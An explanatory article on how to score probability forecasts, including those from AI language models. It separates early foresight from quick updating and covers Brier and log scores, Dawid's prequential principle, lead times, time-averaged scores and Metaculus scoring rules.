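# Scoring AI forecasters for early judgment rather than quick updating

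## What separates foresight from quick correction?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) for how likely an event is. Weather services and election modellers routinely publish such forecasts, and in recent years researchers have asked large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make them too. Researchers usually test forecasts by collecting questions about future events, recording a probability for each, and scoring the probabilities once the outcomes are known.

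Most questions stay open for weeks, and forecasters may change their answers during that time. Someone who has no view on the first day but follows the news closely can finish with a better final answer than someone who judged the question well from the start. Foresight means being accurate long before the outcome, relative to what anyone could have known at that point. Quick correction means becoming accurate by revising soon after informative evidence appears. Both are useful, but an evaluator who confuses them may choose the wrong forecaster for the job.

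### Forecasts that change

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, contains a typical question dated July 1, 2026: will the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter? An official release on August 13 settles it. A question's *open period* runs from the day it opens until it closes or its answer becomes known. A forecast's *lead time* runs from when it is made until the question resolves, so an answer given on July 1 has a lead time of 43 days.

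A forecaster's latest probability is the *standing forecast*. It counts toward the score each day until the forecaster changes it, and each change is a *revision*. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people in a four-year tournament on world politics, where the median question stayed open for 81 days. The average participant made a first forecast and one revision per question, and the revision moved the probability by about 20 percentage points.

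Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, calls a series of forecasts for one fixed event a probability sequence. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the US National Hurricane Center put the chance of tropical-storm winds in New York on October 29 at 0.14 four days ahead, then at 0.31, 0.42 and, the day before, 0.80. Daily forecasts of the next day's wind do not form such a sequence, because each concerns a different event. Later forecasts in a sequence should be better because the forecasters still have the information they had earlier, so the 0.80 is not evidence of better judgment than the 0.14.

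### Scoring a single forecast

The standard measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability given to Yes, and y is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because the scoring systems of the day could tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they expected. A forecaster could find it easier to analyse the scoring formula than the weather.

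The main alternative is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The log score is never positive, and values nearer to zero are better, though many papers flip the sign. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores −0.22. The log and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and the log score is negative infinity.

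Both are *strictly proper*. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a forecaster's expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true belief, and only then. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is q but states p. With probability q the score will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The expected score is

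q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting honestly.

Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of absolute error, |p − y|, which pushes forecasters to extremes. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

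Brier scores are reported in two forms, which causes a good deal of confusion. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. On a yes/no question the errors on Yes and No are equal, so the sum is twice the figure given above. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, and an even-odds forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Atanasov and colleagues use this doubled form. Among recent AI papers, *AlphaBet* (2026), on training a language model to forecast, also sums over all answers. So does *FutureSim* (2026), a replay of past news for AI agents, which then subtracts the sum from 1 so that higher is better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses the single form, in which even odds score 0.25. A Brier score of 0.4 is therefore a little better than an even-odds guess in the doubled form, but a good deal worse in the single form. The example below uses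 the single form.

### Two forecasters and one question

Suppose a question stays open for ten days and resolves Yes. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.8 every day. Forecaster B gives 0.5 until decisive news arrives, and 0.99 from then on. The news arrives on day 8 in Case 1 and on day 2 in Case 2.

| | First forecast | Brier | Log | Last forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
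| A, both cases | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| B, Case 1 (day 8) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| B, Case 2 (day 2) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

B wins if we score only the last forecasts, with an error one four-hundredth of A's, but A wins if we score only the first, 0.04 to 0.25. The log score gives the same reversal, so the choice of formula doesn't explain it. Strict propriety doesn't settle which moment should count either. It means that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its true beliefs at a given moment, and A and B may both have done that on all ten days.

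The two rows for B are also identical, although B spent seven days at even odds in Case 1 and only one in Case 2. To capture that difference, an evaluator has to score the days in between, using either a plain or a weighted average over the open period.

Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, observes that people often judge election models by the number published on the morning of the vote. Beuoy finds this odd because the result will be known within a day, and a forecast from three to five months earlier would be more valuable and a better test of skill. The 2012 race for the US Senate shows how much the date matters, and why a score from one date is not enough to describe a model. The FiveThirtyEight model, whose numbers Regnier reproduces, gave the Republicans a 0.550 chance of a majority on July 29 and 0.047 on November 6, election day. They did not win a majority,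 so the November forecast scores 0.002 and the July one scores 0.30, slightly worse than a coin toss.

### Insight, luck and the skill of revising

A's early forecast of 0.8 looks good because the answer was Yes. Had it been No, A would have scored 0.64 on the first day and B 0.25. Whether A showed good judgment depends on q, the probability of Yes given everything available on day 1. A's expected score is 0.64 − 0.6q, which beats B's 0.25 only if q is above 0.65. A's forecast was exactly right if q was 0.8, but it was overconfident if q was 0.5, when A's expected score would be 0.34.

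A single outcome is compatible with both explanations, and it takes a long record to tell them apart. On a true coin-flip question, the overconfident A outscores the sensible B half the time. A still comes out ahead about 17% of the time over ten independent questions of that kind, and about 6% of the time over twenty.

Revisions make it harder to judge forecasters by their scores. Beuoy imagines one model that starts at 70% and later drops to 30%, and another that stays at 30% throughout. If the event happens, the first model has the better average score. But the scores don't show whether the second model interpreted the evidence correctly sooner, or arrived at 30% for bad reasons while the first updated properly on news.

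In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start, because forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates and someone with real understanding would have kept the good forecast or improved on it. They therefore define foresight as accuracy that counts for more as time passes, which is close to the opposite of foresight in the sense of being right well in advance. Their suspicion is reasonable across many questions but can be wrong on any one of them, because news in the middle of an open period is sometimes misleading, and a careful forecaster who follows it will move away from a good early answer for good reasons.

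They are right, though, that late accuracy takes ability. B had to notice the news, recognise that it was decisive and move far enough, and A did none of this. A's 0.8 in Case 1 was a shrewd early judgment, but keeping it after day 8 was a failure to read the news. The ideal forecaster would have opened at 0.8 and then moved to 0.99.

Ranking human forecasters by their last forecasts would favour a different group of people from ranking them by their first. When Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately, people who revised often had much better last forecasts, but their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's. People with good first forecasts tended to make small revisions, presumably because they started near the right answer and had less to correct. These are correlations, and frequent revisers also looked up more information, so some of their advantage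 may come from effort.

### Who needs which

A planner must decide on day 1 whether to spend 60 on protection against a loss of 100. Protection is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds 0.6. A's day 1 forecast is above that threshold and B's is not, and B's day 8 forecast comes too late for the decision. Someone monitoring the same risk who can still act cheaply on day 9 would do better to use B's forecasts.

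*Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025) compared winter weather advisories with vehicle crashes in the United States and found that earlier advisories reduced crashes even when they were less accurate than later ones. With more notice, people visited fewer places and snowplough crews did more work. An evaluator who looks only at final accuracy misses much of the benefit to users like these.

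Hurricane preparation shows the value of being able to wait. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) estimates that for regions that must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, as is typical of evacuations, each six-hour cut in the required notice can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) criticises treating preparation as a single decision based on a single forecast, because this ignores what an emergency manager gains by waiting for the next forecast. A manager who can wait therefore wants a forecaster who updates well.

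### What could be known at the time

A forecaster can score well early in the open period without foresight, as Case 2 shows. B forecasts 0.99 on day 2 and is far more accurate than A for the remaining eight days. But the decisive news was already out when B made that forecast, and anyone who read it could have said the same, so B's early accuracy is quick correction.

Let q now be the chance of Yes given the evidence available on a certain day. The identity from the propriety proof then splits the expected Brier score into (p − q)², the forecaster's own error, and q(1 − q), the uncertainty that the evidence leaves. Suppose the evidence on day 1 supports 0.8 and the news on day 8 raises that to 0.99. A flawless forecaster expects a score of 0.16 on day 1 and about 0.01 on day 8, a sixteenfold improvement that comes entirely from the news, not from better judgment.

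Questions also differ in how predictable they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calculates that a forecaster who knows only how often a type of event occurs would have an expected score of 0.25 if it happens half the time, and 0.0475 if it happens 5% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both how predictable the situations were and how well the forecaster performed. New evidence can also improve scores. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), language models forecast the same events at several dates. Models with research tools improved as events unfolded, mostly over the intervals in which new evidence had appeared, while models without the tools barely changed.

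Nobody observes q directly, so evaluators need a stand-in. Yang and colleagues use the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, recorded at the moment of the model's forecast. The model and the market then have the same lead time and much the same public evidence, which makes the comparison fairer than one between raw scores at different dates. Several language models had better Brier scores than the market far ahead of resolution, and the market overtook them as resolution approached. The price is an imperfect stand-in, however. If a model could reliably beat it weeks ahead, the price did not reflect everything that could be known at that point, and a forecaster who only matched it may also have missed something.

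## What does the prequential principle require of a forecaster's score?

The statistician Philip Dawid developed a way of judging forecasters that compares their announced probabilities only with what happened. It needs no stand-in for q, the probability that the available evidence supports. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid wrote mainly about weather forecasts and argued that nobody needs to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he presented the general approach under the name "prequential", which joins "predictive" and "sequential".

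### Forecast first, outcome second

*Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) describes the procedure for yes/no events. In each round the forecaster announces a probability p, and then the outcome y arrives, either 1 or 0. The forecaster knows all earlier outcomes and may use any other information available at the time. After n rounds the evaluator has the list p₁, y₁, p₂, y₂, …, pₙ, yₙ.

Each forecast in the list concerns only the next outcome, which statisticians call forecasting one step ahead. A weather forecaster, for example, predicts tomorrow's weather each day, having already seen how yesterday's forecast turned out. Dawid points out that the forecaster does not issue forecasts for every day of the coming year on 31 December.

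One condition is that the forecaster must commit to a probability before seeing the outcome. Dawid calls this "no peeping" in his lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. Dated records are enough to enforce it for people. But a language model's training data may include the outcome, so a test that replays old news meets the condition only if nothing the model learned reveals the outcome.

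### The weak principle: only forecasts and outcomes count

*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the principle. Under the weak form, any measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. A mean Brier score satisfies this because anyone can compute it from the forecasts and outcomes, without knowing whether the probabilities came from a physical model, a hunch or another forecaster's website.

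The weak principle also denies credit for forecasts that nobody issued. Suppose a forecaster watches tosses of a bent coin and starts out regarding every degree of bias as equally likely. After r heads in n tosses, the laws of probability then give the next head a chance of

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

The forecaster first gives heads a probability of 1/2, then raises it to 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the forecasts settle near 0.8. But before the first toss, the forecaster would have given heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, including the thousandth. If an evaluator scored those initial probabilities instead, an excellent forecaster would look badly wrong.

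Dawid and Vovk use a criterion of this kind as an example of violating the weak principle. The evaluator cannot work out those initial probabilities from the list, because forecasters with different initial views may make the same forecasts along the sequence that actually occurs.

In the example, a probability for the thousandth toss, given before the first, is a forecast with a very long lead time, and an evaluator can score it only by asking for it at the start. A forecaster who is asked only on the eve of an event gets no credit for having seen it coming earlier, and neither does one who claims afterwards to have foreseen it. Because the score doesn't depend on the forecaster's reasoning, it can reward foresight only through the dates on which the evaluator asks for forecasts.

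Dawid makes explicit that the principle bars an evaluator from considering how the forecaster would have behaved had events gone differently. The drawback is that someone who gives 0.9 to everything scores as well as a careful analyst for as long as the events keep happening, and only a longer or more varied record will distinguish them.

### The strong principle: verdicts that need no model of the world

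A poor score may be bad luck. To judge how likely that is, a statistician would normally need a model of how the outcomes arise. The strong prequential principle requires tests that work without one. Davis (2014) writes in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, a paper on how banks can check their own risk forecasts, that the test should depend on whether the forecaster's probabilities agree with the process generating the data, not on what that process is.

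Dawid and Vovk explain the idea by imagining that nature colludes with the forecaster, so that after a forecast of 0.3, the event happens with probability 0.3. No forecaster could match probabilities to outcomes better, so a sound test should rarely reject this one, whatever forecasts he or she makes.

One test that qualifies checks *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of events. It uses the statistic

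Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

With enough forecasts and correct probabilities, Z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 or below about −2 are suspicious. For example, if a forecaster says 0.1 on fifty days and 0.9 on fifty others, the expected number of events is 50 and the denominator of Z is √9 = 3. Anything from 44 to 56 events is unremarkable, but 60 events would give a Z of 3.3, which even an evaluator who knows no meteorology can tell is hard to attribute to chance.

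Other tests fail the strong principle. In Dawid and Vovk's counterexample, one forecaster of a numerical quantity expects each value to be about half the previous one, and another expects values around 2 regardless of the past. Every value turns out to be 4, so the two forecasters issue the same forecasts throughout. Suppose a test takes a single later value and calculates the probability, as of the very start, of a value at least that high. This probability is 0.00027 under the first forecaster's model and 0.023 under the second's, so the test gives different results for identical records. As with the coin, the test relies on long-range forecasts that neither forecaster issued.

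People who forecast world events read the news as well as the results of earlier questions. Dawid and Vovk therefore add a "super-strong" version of the principle, in which the forecaster may also use outside information, such as temperatures when predicting rain. Their main tests, including the one for calibration, still work with this added information. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), which tests changing predictions by betting against them, takes this version as one of its starting points.

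In a 2022 interview, published as *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid called the prequential principle "a rather vague principle" and said he was as confused about it as when he introduced it. He also doubted that it had changed what many people do. Davis gives some reason to think Dawid understated its influence, since financial firms universally use related methods under the name of back-testing, though they rarely apply the principles formally. But the principle is vague, as Dawid said. Its weak form rules out certain kinds of evidence but doesn't tell an evaluator whether to use the Brier score or the log score, or how far ahead the questions should look.

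### What the total log loss measures

The *log loss* is the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Added up over a sequence of one-step-ahead forecasts, it has a simple meaning. Let fᵢ be the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened in round i, which is pᵢ if the event occurred and 1 − pᵢ if it did not. Suppose the forecasts all come from one joint distribution P, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Then fᵢ is the probability of yᵢ given the earlier outcomes, and the chain rule of probability says

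P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

(−log f₁) + (−log f₂) + … + (−log fₙ) = −log P(y₁, …, yₙ)

The left side is the total log loss, and the right side is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

If the bent coin lands heads three times, the forecaster who learns from the tosses has given those results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, whose product is 1/4. The three log losses are 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, which add up to 1.39, or −log(1/4). A forecaster who insists that the coin is fair gives the sequence a probability of 1/8 and has a total loss of 2.08. The difference of 0.69 is log 2, because the first forecaster gave the sequence twice the probability. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and Dawid stresses that it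 can be used here to compare forecasters without assuming that either has the right model.

The same quantity can be interpreted as a message length in data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), explains that a probability distribution corresponds to a code in which a message's length is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, the learner needs 2 bits to describe the three heads and the believer in a fair coin needs 3. Dawid and Vovk use betting instead. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at one forecaster's odds, using another forecaster's probabilities to choose the stakes. If the gambler uses the learner's probabilities and bets at fair-coin odds, the £1 becomes £2 after three heads. If such a gambler's capital grows without limit, the forecaster who offered the odds is discredited.

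Unlike total log loss, the total Brier score depends on more than the joint probability the forecasts give to the outcomes. If two events both happen, forecasts of 0.5 and then 0.5 give the pair a probability of 0.25, as do forecasts of 0.25 and then 1. The total log loss is the same in both cases, but the Brier scores add up to 0.50 in the first and 0.56 in the second.

The joint distribution over a whole sequence exists before the first outcome, but it includes the forecaster's plan for learning, so the probability it assigns to the sequence does not measure foresight alone. The coin forecaster gained an advantage by raising the probability of heads after each head, not by knowing at the outset that the coin was bent towards heads. A low total log loss can come from good initial beliefs or from rapid learning, and we cannot tell which from the total.

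### The same forecasters at one day and at thirty

Lead time can separate early judgment from quick updating. Suppose an event may happen on each of 100 days, with a probability of 0.1 on days 1 to 50 and 0.9 on days 51 to 100. Forecaster C foresees the jump and always gives the right probability. Forecaster D forecasts 0.1 until it has seen five days of outcomes after the jump, and then switches to 0.9.

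First, the evaluator asks each evening about the next day. C's expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 every day, the unavoidable uncertainty. D matches this except on days 51 to 55, when a forecast of 0.1 against a true chance of 0.9 adds 0.8² = 0.64 and brings the expected score to 0.73. D's mean is

(95 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.73) / 100 = 0.122

Now let the evaluator ask instead for the probability of the event thirty days later, and score the same 100 outcomes. D still recognises the jump on the evening of day 55, but the forecast issued that evening is for day 85. All the forecasts for days 51 to 84 have already gone in at 0.1, so D is wrong on 34 days:

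(66 × 0.09 + 34 × 0.73) / 100 ≈ 0.308

C's score remains 0.090. More generally, a forecaster who needs d outcomes to notice the jump and must answer L days ahead has an expected mean score of 0.09 + 0.0064 × (d + L − 1), when d + L − 1 is at most 50. The table also includes a forecaster who needs only one outcome.

| Lead time | C, foresees the jump | Needs one outcome | D, needs five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
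| 1 day | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| 7 days | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| 14 days | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.205 |
| 30 days | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.308 |

The gap between the alert forecaster and D is about 0.026 at every lead time, so asking earlier doesn't change the reward for noticing quickly. The gap between C and the alert forecaster grows from 0.006 to 0.192 as the lead time increases. With a lead time of one day, an evaluator can barely distinguish someone who knew what was coming from someone who reacted overnight. At thirty days, both correctors do worse than someone who always forecasts 0.5, which scores 0.25.

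The calibration test is no better at detecting D one day ahead. D's forecasts fall short by an expected four events over the five bad days, which gives a Z of about 1.3, well within the normal range. The log loss is more sensitive. If the event happens on all five of those days, C's probability for that run of outcomes is 9⁵ = 59,049 times D's, and if it happens on four of them, 729 times. But the alert forecaster can fall behind C by a factor of at most 9.

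One lucky guess would have given C the same advantage at thirty days. D's 34 days of errors all come from missing a single jump, so an evaluator needs a record with many jumps before crediting C with skill.

### What longer lead times cost

When Vovk and Shafer asked Dawid how much his theory depended on forecasting one step ahead, he replied that the attractive results seemed to require it. If someone forecasts a week ahead every day, he said, the conclusions start to depend on assumptions about how the data arise. He called forecasting a week ahead "a pretty important problem, but I don't know what to do with it".

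Suppose the next two days will be either both wet or both dry, with even odds, and a forecaster knows this. If the forecaster predicts one day at a time and both days are wet, the forecasts for rain are 0.5 and then 1. Their product is 0.5, the correct probability of the sequence. If the forecaster has to give both forecasts before the first day, they are 0.5 and 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The total log loss is then no longer the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the sequence.

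The calibration test also fails. Suppose the example covers 100 days that will be all wet or all dry. A faultless forecaster who has to forecast every day in advance gives 0.5 each time, and the number of wet days is then 50 above or below the forecast total. The denominator of Z is 5, so Z is 10 or −10 and the test wrongly rejects the forecaster. To repair the test, the evaluator would need to know how strongly one day's weather depends on another's, which is the kind of assumption the strong principle was meant to remove.

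A Brier score is strictly proper at a lead time of thirty days, just as it is at one day, and a table like the one above still compares two forecasters fairly when both answer on the same dates. However, it becomes harder to tell whether a difference between their scores is larger than chance would produce.

Thinning the record to one forecast every thirty days partly solves the problem. Forecasts for days 31, 61 and 91, issued on the evenings of days 1, 31 and 61, follow Dawid's procedure because each one comes after the previous outcome in the series. News from the days in between counts as outside information, which the super-strong principle permits. But a hundred days yield only three or four forecasts per series, and the thirty interleaved series are not independent. Testing long-range forecasts therefore takes a much longer record than testing next-day forecasts.

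### Testing a model before training it

In machine learning, "prequential" usually refers to a way of evaluating models on data that arrive continuously, such as card payments or electricity demand. The engineer scores the current model's prediction of each new record before using that record to update the model. This is also called *test-then-train*. The tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* explains that no observation contributes to its own forecast, which prevents the inflated scores that come from testing a model on data it has already learned.

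Cross-validation, the more common method, also keeps test data out of training, but it uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. A record from March may therefore help predict one from February, and vice versa. Dawid notes that the sequential method avoids this mutual dependence. It also matches the situation of a forecaster who has only past data.

Old errors may say little about a model that has since changed, so engineers often let them fade. If sₙ is the latest score and α is a number between 0 and 1, the faded average is

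(sₙ + α·sₙ₋₁ + α²·sₙ₋₂ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …)

With α = 0.9, the ten most recent scores carry about 65% of the weight. Applied to forecaster D's next-day forecasts, this average has an expected value of 0.353 at the end of day 55, just after the five bad days. By day 100 it has fallen to 0.092, close to C's 0.090. That is useful to an operator who wants to know whether a model works today, because D has by then been forecasting correctly for weeks. But the average is a poor measure of foresight, because the only five days on which C and D differed now carry less than half a percent of the weight.

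Fading weights depend on when an outcome arrived in the stream, not on how far ahead the forecast was made. If a thirty-day forecast and a one-day forecast both resolved this morning, both get full weight. Favouring recent performance is therefore a separate choice from favouring forecasts made close to the outcome, although both can reduce the credit for foresight.

### Many forecasts of one event

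Questions that stay open for weeks depart further from Dawid's procedure, in which each forecast has its own outcome, known before the next forecast is due. On an open question, a forecaster may give ten daily probabilities before learning the single outcome that applies to all of them.

Suppose the true chance is 0.8 and a forecaster says 0.8 ten times. If the forecasts concern ten independent events, the mean Brier score has an expected value of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.076, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If they all concern one event, the expected value is still 0.16, but the standard deviation is 0.24, the same as for a single forecast, because all ten scores are 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

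Adding up log losses is also misleading here. Ten forecasts of 0.8 multiply to 0.107, but the forecaster never gave the event a probability of 0.107. The chain rule applies to a series of different outcomes, and these forecasts are all about the same one.

Daily forecasts of one event show when the forecaster reached a view. But an evaluator who collects 81 daily forecasts on each of 20 questions has 1,620 probabilities and only 20 outcomes to check them against.

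## How does a time-averaged Brier score reward early forecasts?

An evaluator with 81 daily forecasts of one event usually wants one number for the whole question. The most common choice is the *time-averaged Brier score*, which is the mean of the standing forecast's daily Brier scores over the open period:

Time-averaged Brier score = (1/T) × [(p₁ − y)² + (p₂ − y)² + … + (p_T − y)²]

T is the number of days in the open period, pₜ is the standing forecast on day t, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If a forecaster never revises, the time-averaged score equals the Brier score of their single forecast.

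The US intelligence research agency IARPA used this score in its four-year Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, in which the Good Judgment Project, the team that identified the so-called superforecasters, competed. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes the official procedure, in which the organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged the results across questions, so that every question counted equally. If a forecaster averages 0.04 on a question open for 10 days and 0.20 on one open for 90, the two-step average is 0.12. Pooling all 100 days would give 0.184, because 90 of the daily scores come from the long question. Weighting the questions equally makes a day on the short question count nine times as much as a day on the long one.

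### Credit depends on when the news arrives

In the ten-day example, forecaster A stays at 0.8, and forecaster B moves from 0.5 to 0.99 when the decisive news arrives. If the news comes on day 8, B has a Brier score of 0.25 for seven days and 0.0001 for three, an average of 0.175. If it comes on day 2, B has a score of 0.25 for one day and 0.0001 for nine, an average of 0.025. The last column of the table adds the ideal forecaster, who starts at 0.8 like A and moves to 0.99 when the news arrives, like B.

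| | A | B | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (news on day 8) | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.028 |
| Case 2 (news on day 2) | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

So A wins in Case 1 and B wins in Case 2, although each judged the question the same way before the news in both cases. A's error is smaller than B's by 0.21 on each day before the news and larger by about 0.04 on each day after it. A therefore wins if B spends more than about 16% of the open period at even odds. On a ten-day question, the news has to arrive on day 3 or later for A to win.

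B and the ideal forecaster differ only in their forecasts before the news, so the gap between their scores is the reward for early judgment alone. This gap equals 0.21 times the share of the open period that passes before the news. It is 0.147 in Case 1 and 0.021 in Case 2, so the same insight earns seven times as much in Case 1.

A time-averaged Brier score is a reasonable way to reward forecasters if the aim is to have good probabilities available for as many days as possible. It is less satisfactory as a measure of skill, because a forecaster who opened at 0.8 had no control over when the news came. Comparisons are still fair between people who answered the same questions on the same days. But a record made up of questions that the news settled early is weak evidence of foresight, however many days it covers.

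The average can also give forecasters with different weaknesses nearly the same score. B scores 0.175 in Case 1 after having no view for a week and then reacting to the news at once. A forecaster who overlooks decisive news on day 2 and catches up only on day 8 also scores 0.175, but because of poor correction. A forecaster who says 0.58 on all ten days, with little early view and no reaction to the news, scores 0.176.

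### Days without a forecast

In ACE, the competing teams had to submit a forecast for every open question every day, so the official score needed no rule for missing days. Individual forecasters, however, join late or skip questions, so researchers have to decide how to treat the days before someone's first forecast. Schuler and colleagues compare three rules for this.

The simplest rule is to leave out the days when a person had no standing forecast and average over the rest, so T in the formula becomes the number of days when they had one. The evaluator can instead fill each missing day with the mean score of everyone who had a forecast that day, or with the score of an even-odds forecast, which is 0.25 on a yes/no question (Schuler and colleagues, who use the doubled form, write 0.5).

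Suppose Forecaster E makes no forecast in Case 1 until the news arrives on day 8, then forecasts 0.99. E knows no more than B in the first week and reacts to the news the same way. If A and B are the only other forecasters, their mean score on days 1 to 7 is 0.145.

| Rule for missing days | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.0001 |
| Fill in the group's mean score | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.102 |
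| Charge the even-odds score | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Leaving the days out makes E by far the best of the three forecasters, and E even beats the ideal forecaster, who scored 0.028. This rule therefore rewards forecasters for waiting until the answer is nearly certain.

Filling in missing days with the group's mean removes most of that advantage, but E still beats B because the mean includes A's good early forecast. E also benefits as the group's forecasts improve. If E waits until day 10 instead of day 8, E's score rises only from 0.102 to 0.106, because the group has already updated on the news by then. If missing days were scored at even odds instead, the same delay would raise E's score from 0.175 to 0.225.

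The even-odds charge correctly treats B and E alike, but it can give too much credit for merely entering a forecast. If events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the event can enter 0.05 on the first day and gain, on average, about 0.20 a day over someone who stays silent.

Most research from the Good Judgment Project left missing days out of the average. Schuler and colleagues list 22 publications on superforecasting, and 19 of them did this, including the early papers that identified the top 2% of participants as superforecasters. The other three, including the 2020 study of small revisions by Atanasov and colleagues, filled in the group's mean. None assigned the even-odds score, which Schuler and colleagues propose and use in their own measure, where late days have more weight. These choices mean that participants could have improved their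 published scores by waiting, but they don't show that the superforecasters did so.

### How Metaculus averages over time

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, once let people score well with a prediction made just before a question closed. In its announcement of the switch to time-averaging, *New scoring system* (2016), Metaculus said it wanted to reward players for predicting early and for being right for as much of the time as possible. It acknowledged the drawback that a last-minute prediction now had very little effect, and considered basing part of the score on the final prediction alone.

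The site uses the log score rather than the Brier score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its *Baseline score* compares a forecast with even odds. If P is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score on a yes/no question is

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

Higher scores are better: an even-odds forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The Metaculus FAQ gives the example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. A user gives no forecast on day 1, 40% on day 2, 70% on day 3, nothing new on day 4 and 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. In practice, Metaculus averages over exact times instead of whole days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for an hour.

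Day 1 scores 0 because the user hadn't forecast yet. A forecast of even odds also scores 0, so the Baseline score in effect treats missing days as even-odds forecasts.

The *Peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. If N other people gave the actual outcome probabilities P₁ to P_N, then

Peer score = 100 × [(ln P − ln P₁) + … + (ln P − ln P_N)] / N

The Peer scores on a question add up to zero. A day without a forecast again counts as 0, but here 0 means matching the average of the other forecasters' log scores, so a latecomer is treated much as under the group-mean rule. The table applies both formulas to Case 1.

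| Case 1 | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | +68 | +30 | +30 |
| Peer score | +27 | −30 | +3 |

B and E tie on the Baseline score. On the Peer score, B loses heavily for a week of forecasting even odds while A was at 0.8, but E loses nothing for a week without a forecast. Someone who has no opinion and fears that others do is therefore better off not forecasting. Someone who expects to beat the others should start as soon as possible, because every day of delay replaces a positive score with a zero.

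Metaculus also records *coverage*, the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a standing forecast. Someone who starts when the question opens has a coverage of 100%, and E's is 30%. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site calculates its Peer Accuracy ranking by dividing the sum of a user's Peer scores by the sum of the coverages. This gives the user's average Peer score while a forecast was standing, so the ranking in effect leaves out missing days. That does less harm here than with Brier scores, because E's competitors on days 8 to 10 had seen the same news and E gets credit only for doing better than they did.

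The site limits how much a user can gain from a few lucky forecasts. It normally divides a user's total score by their total coverage, but if coverage is below 30, equivalent to 30 questions forecast from start to finish, it divides by 30 instead. A user who stays 20 points ahead of the others throughout ten full questions has a total of 200 and ends up with 6.7 instead of 20.

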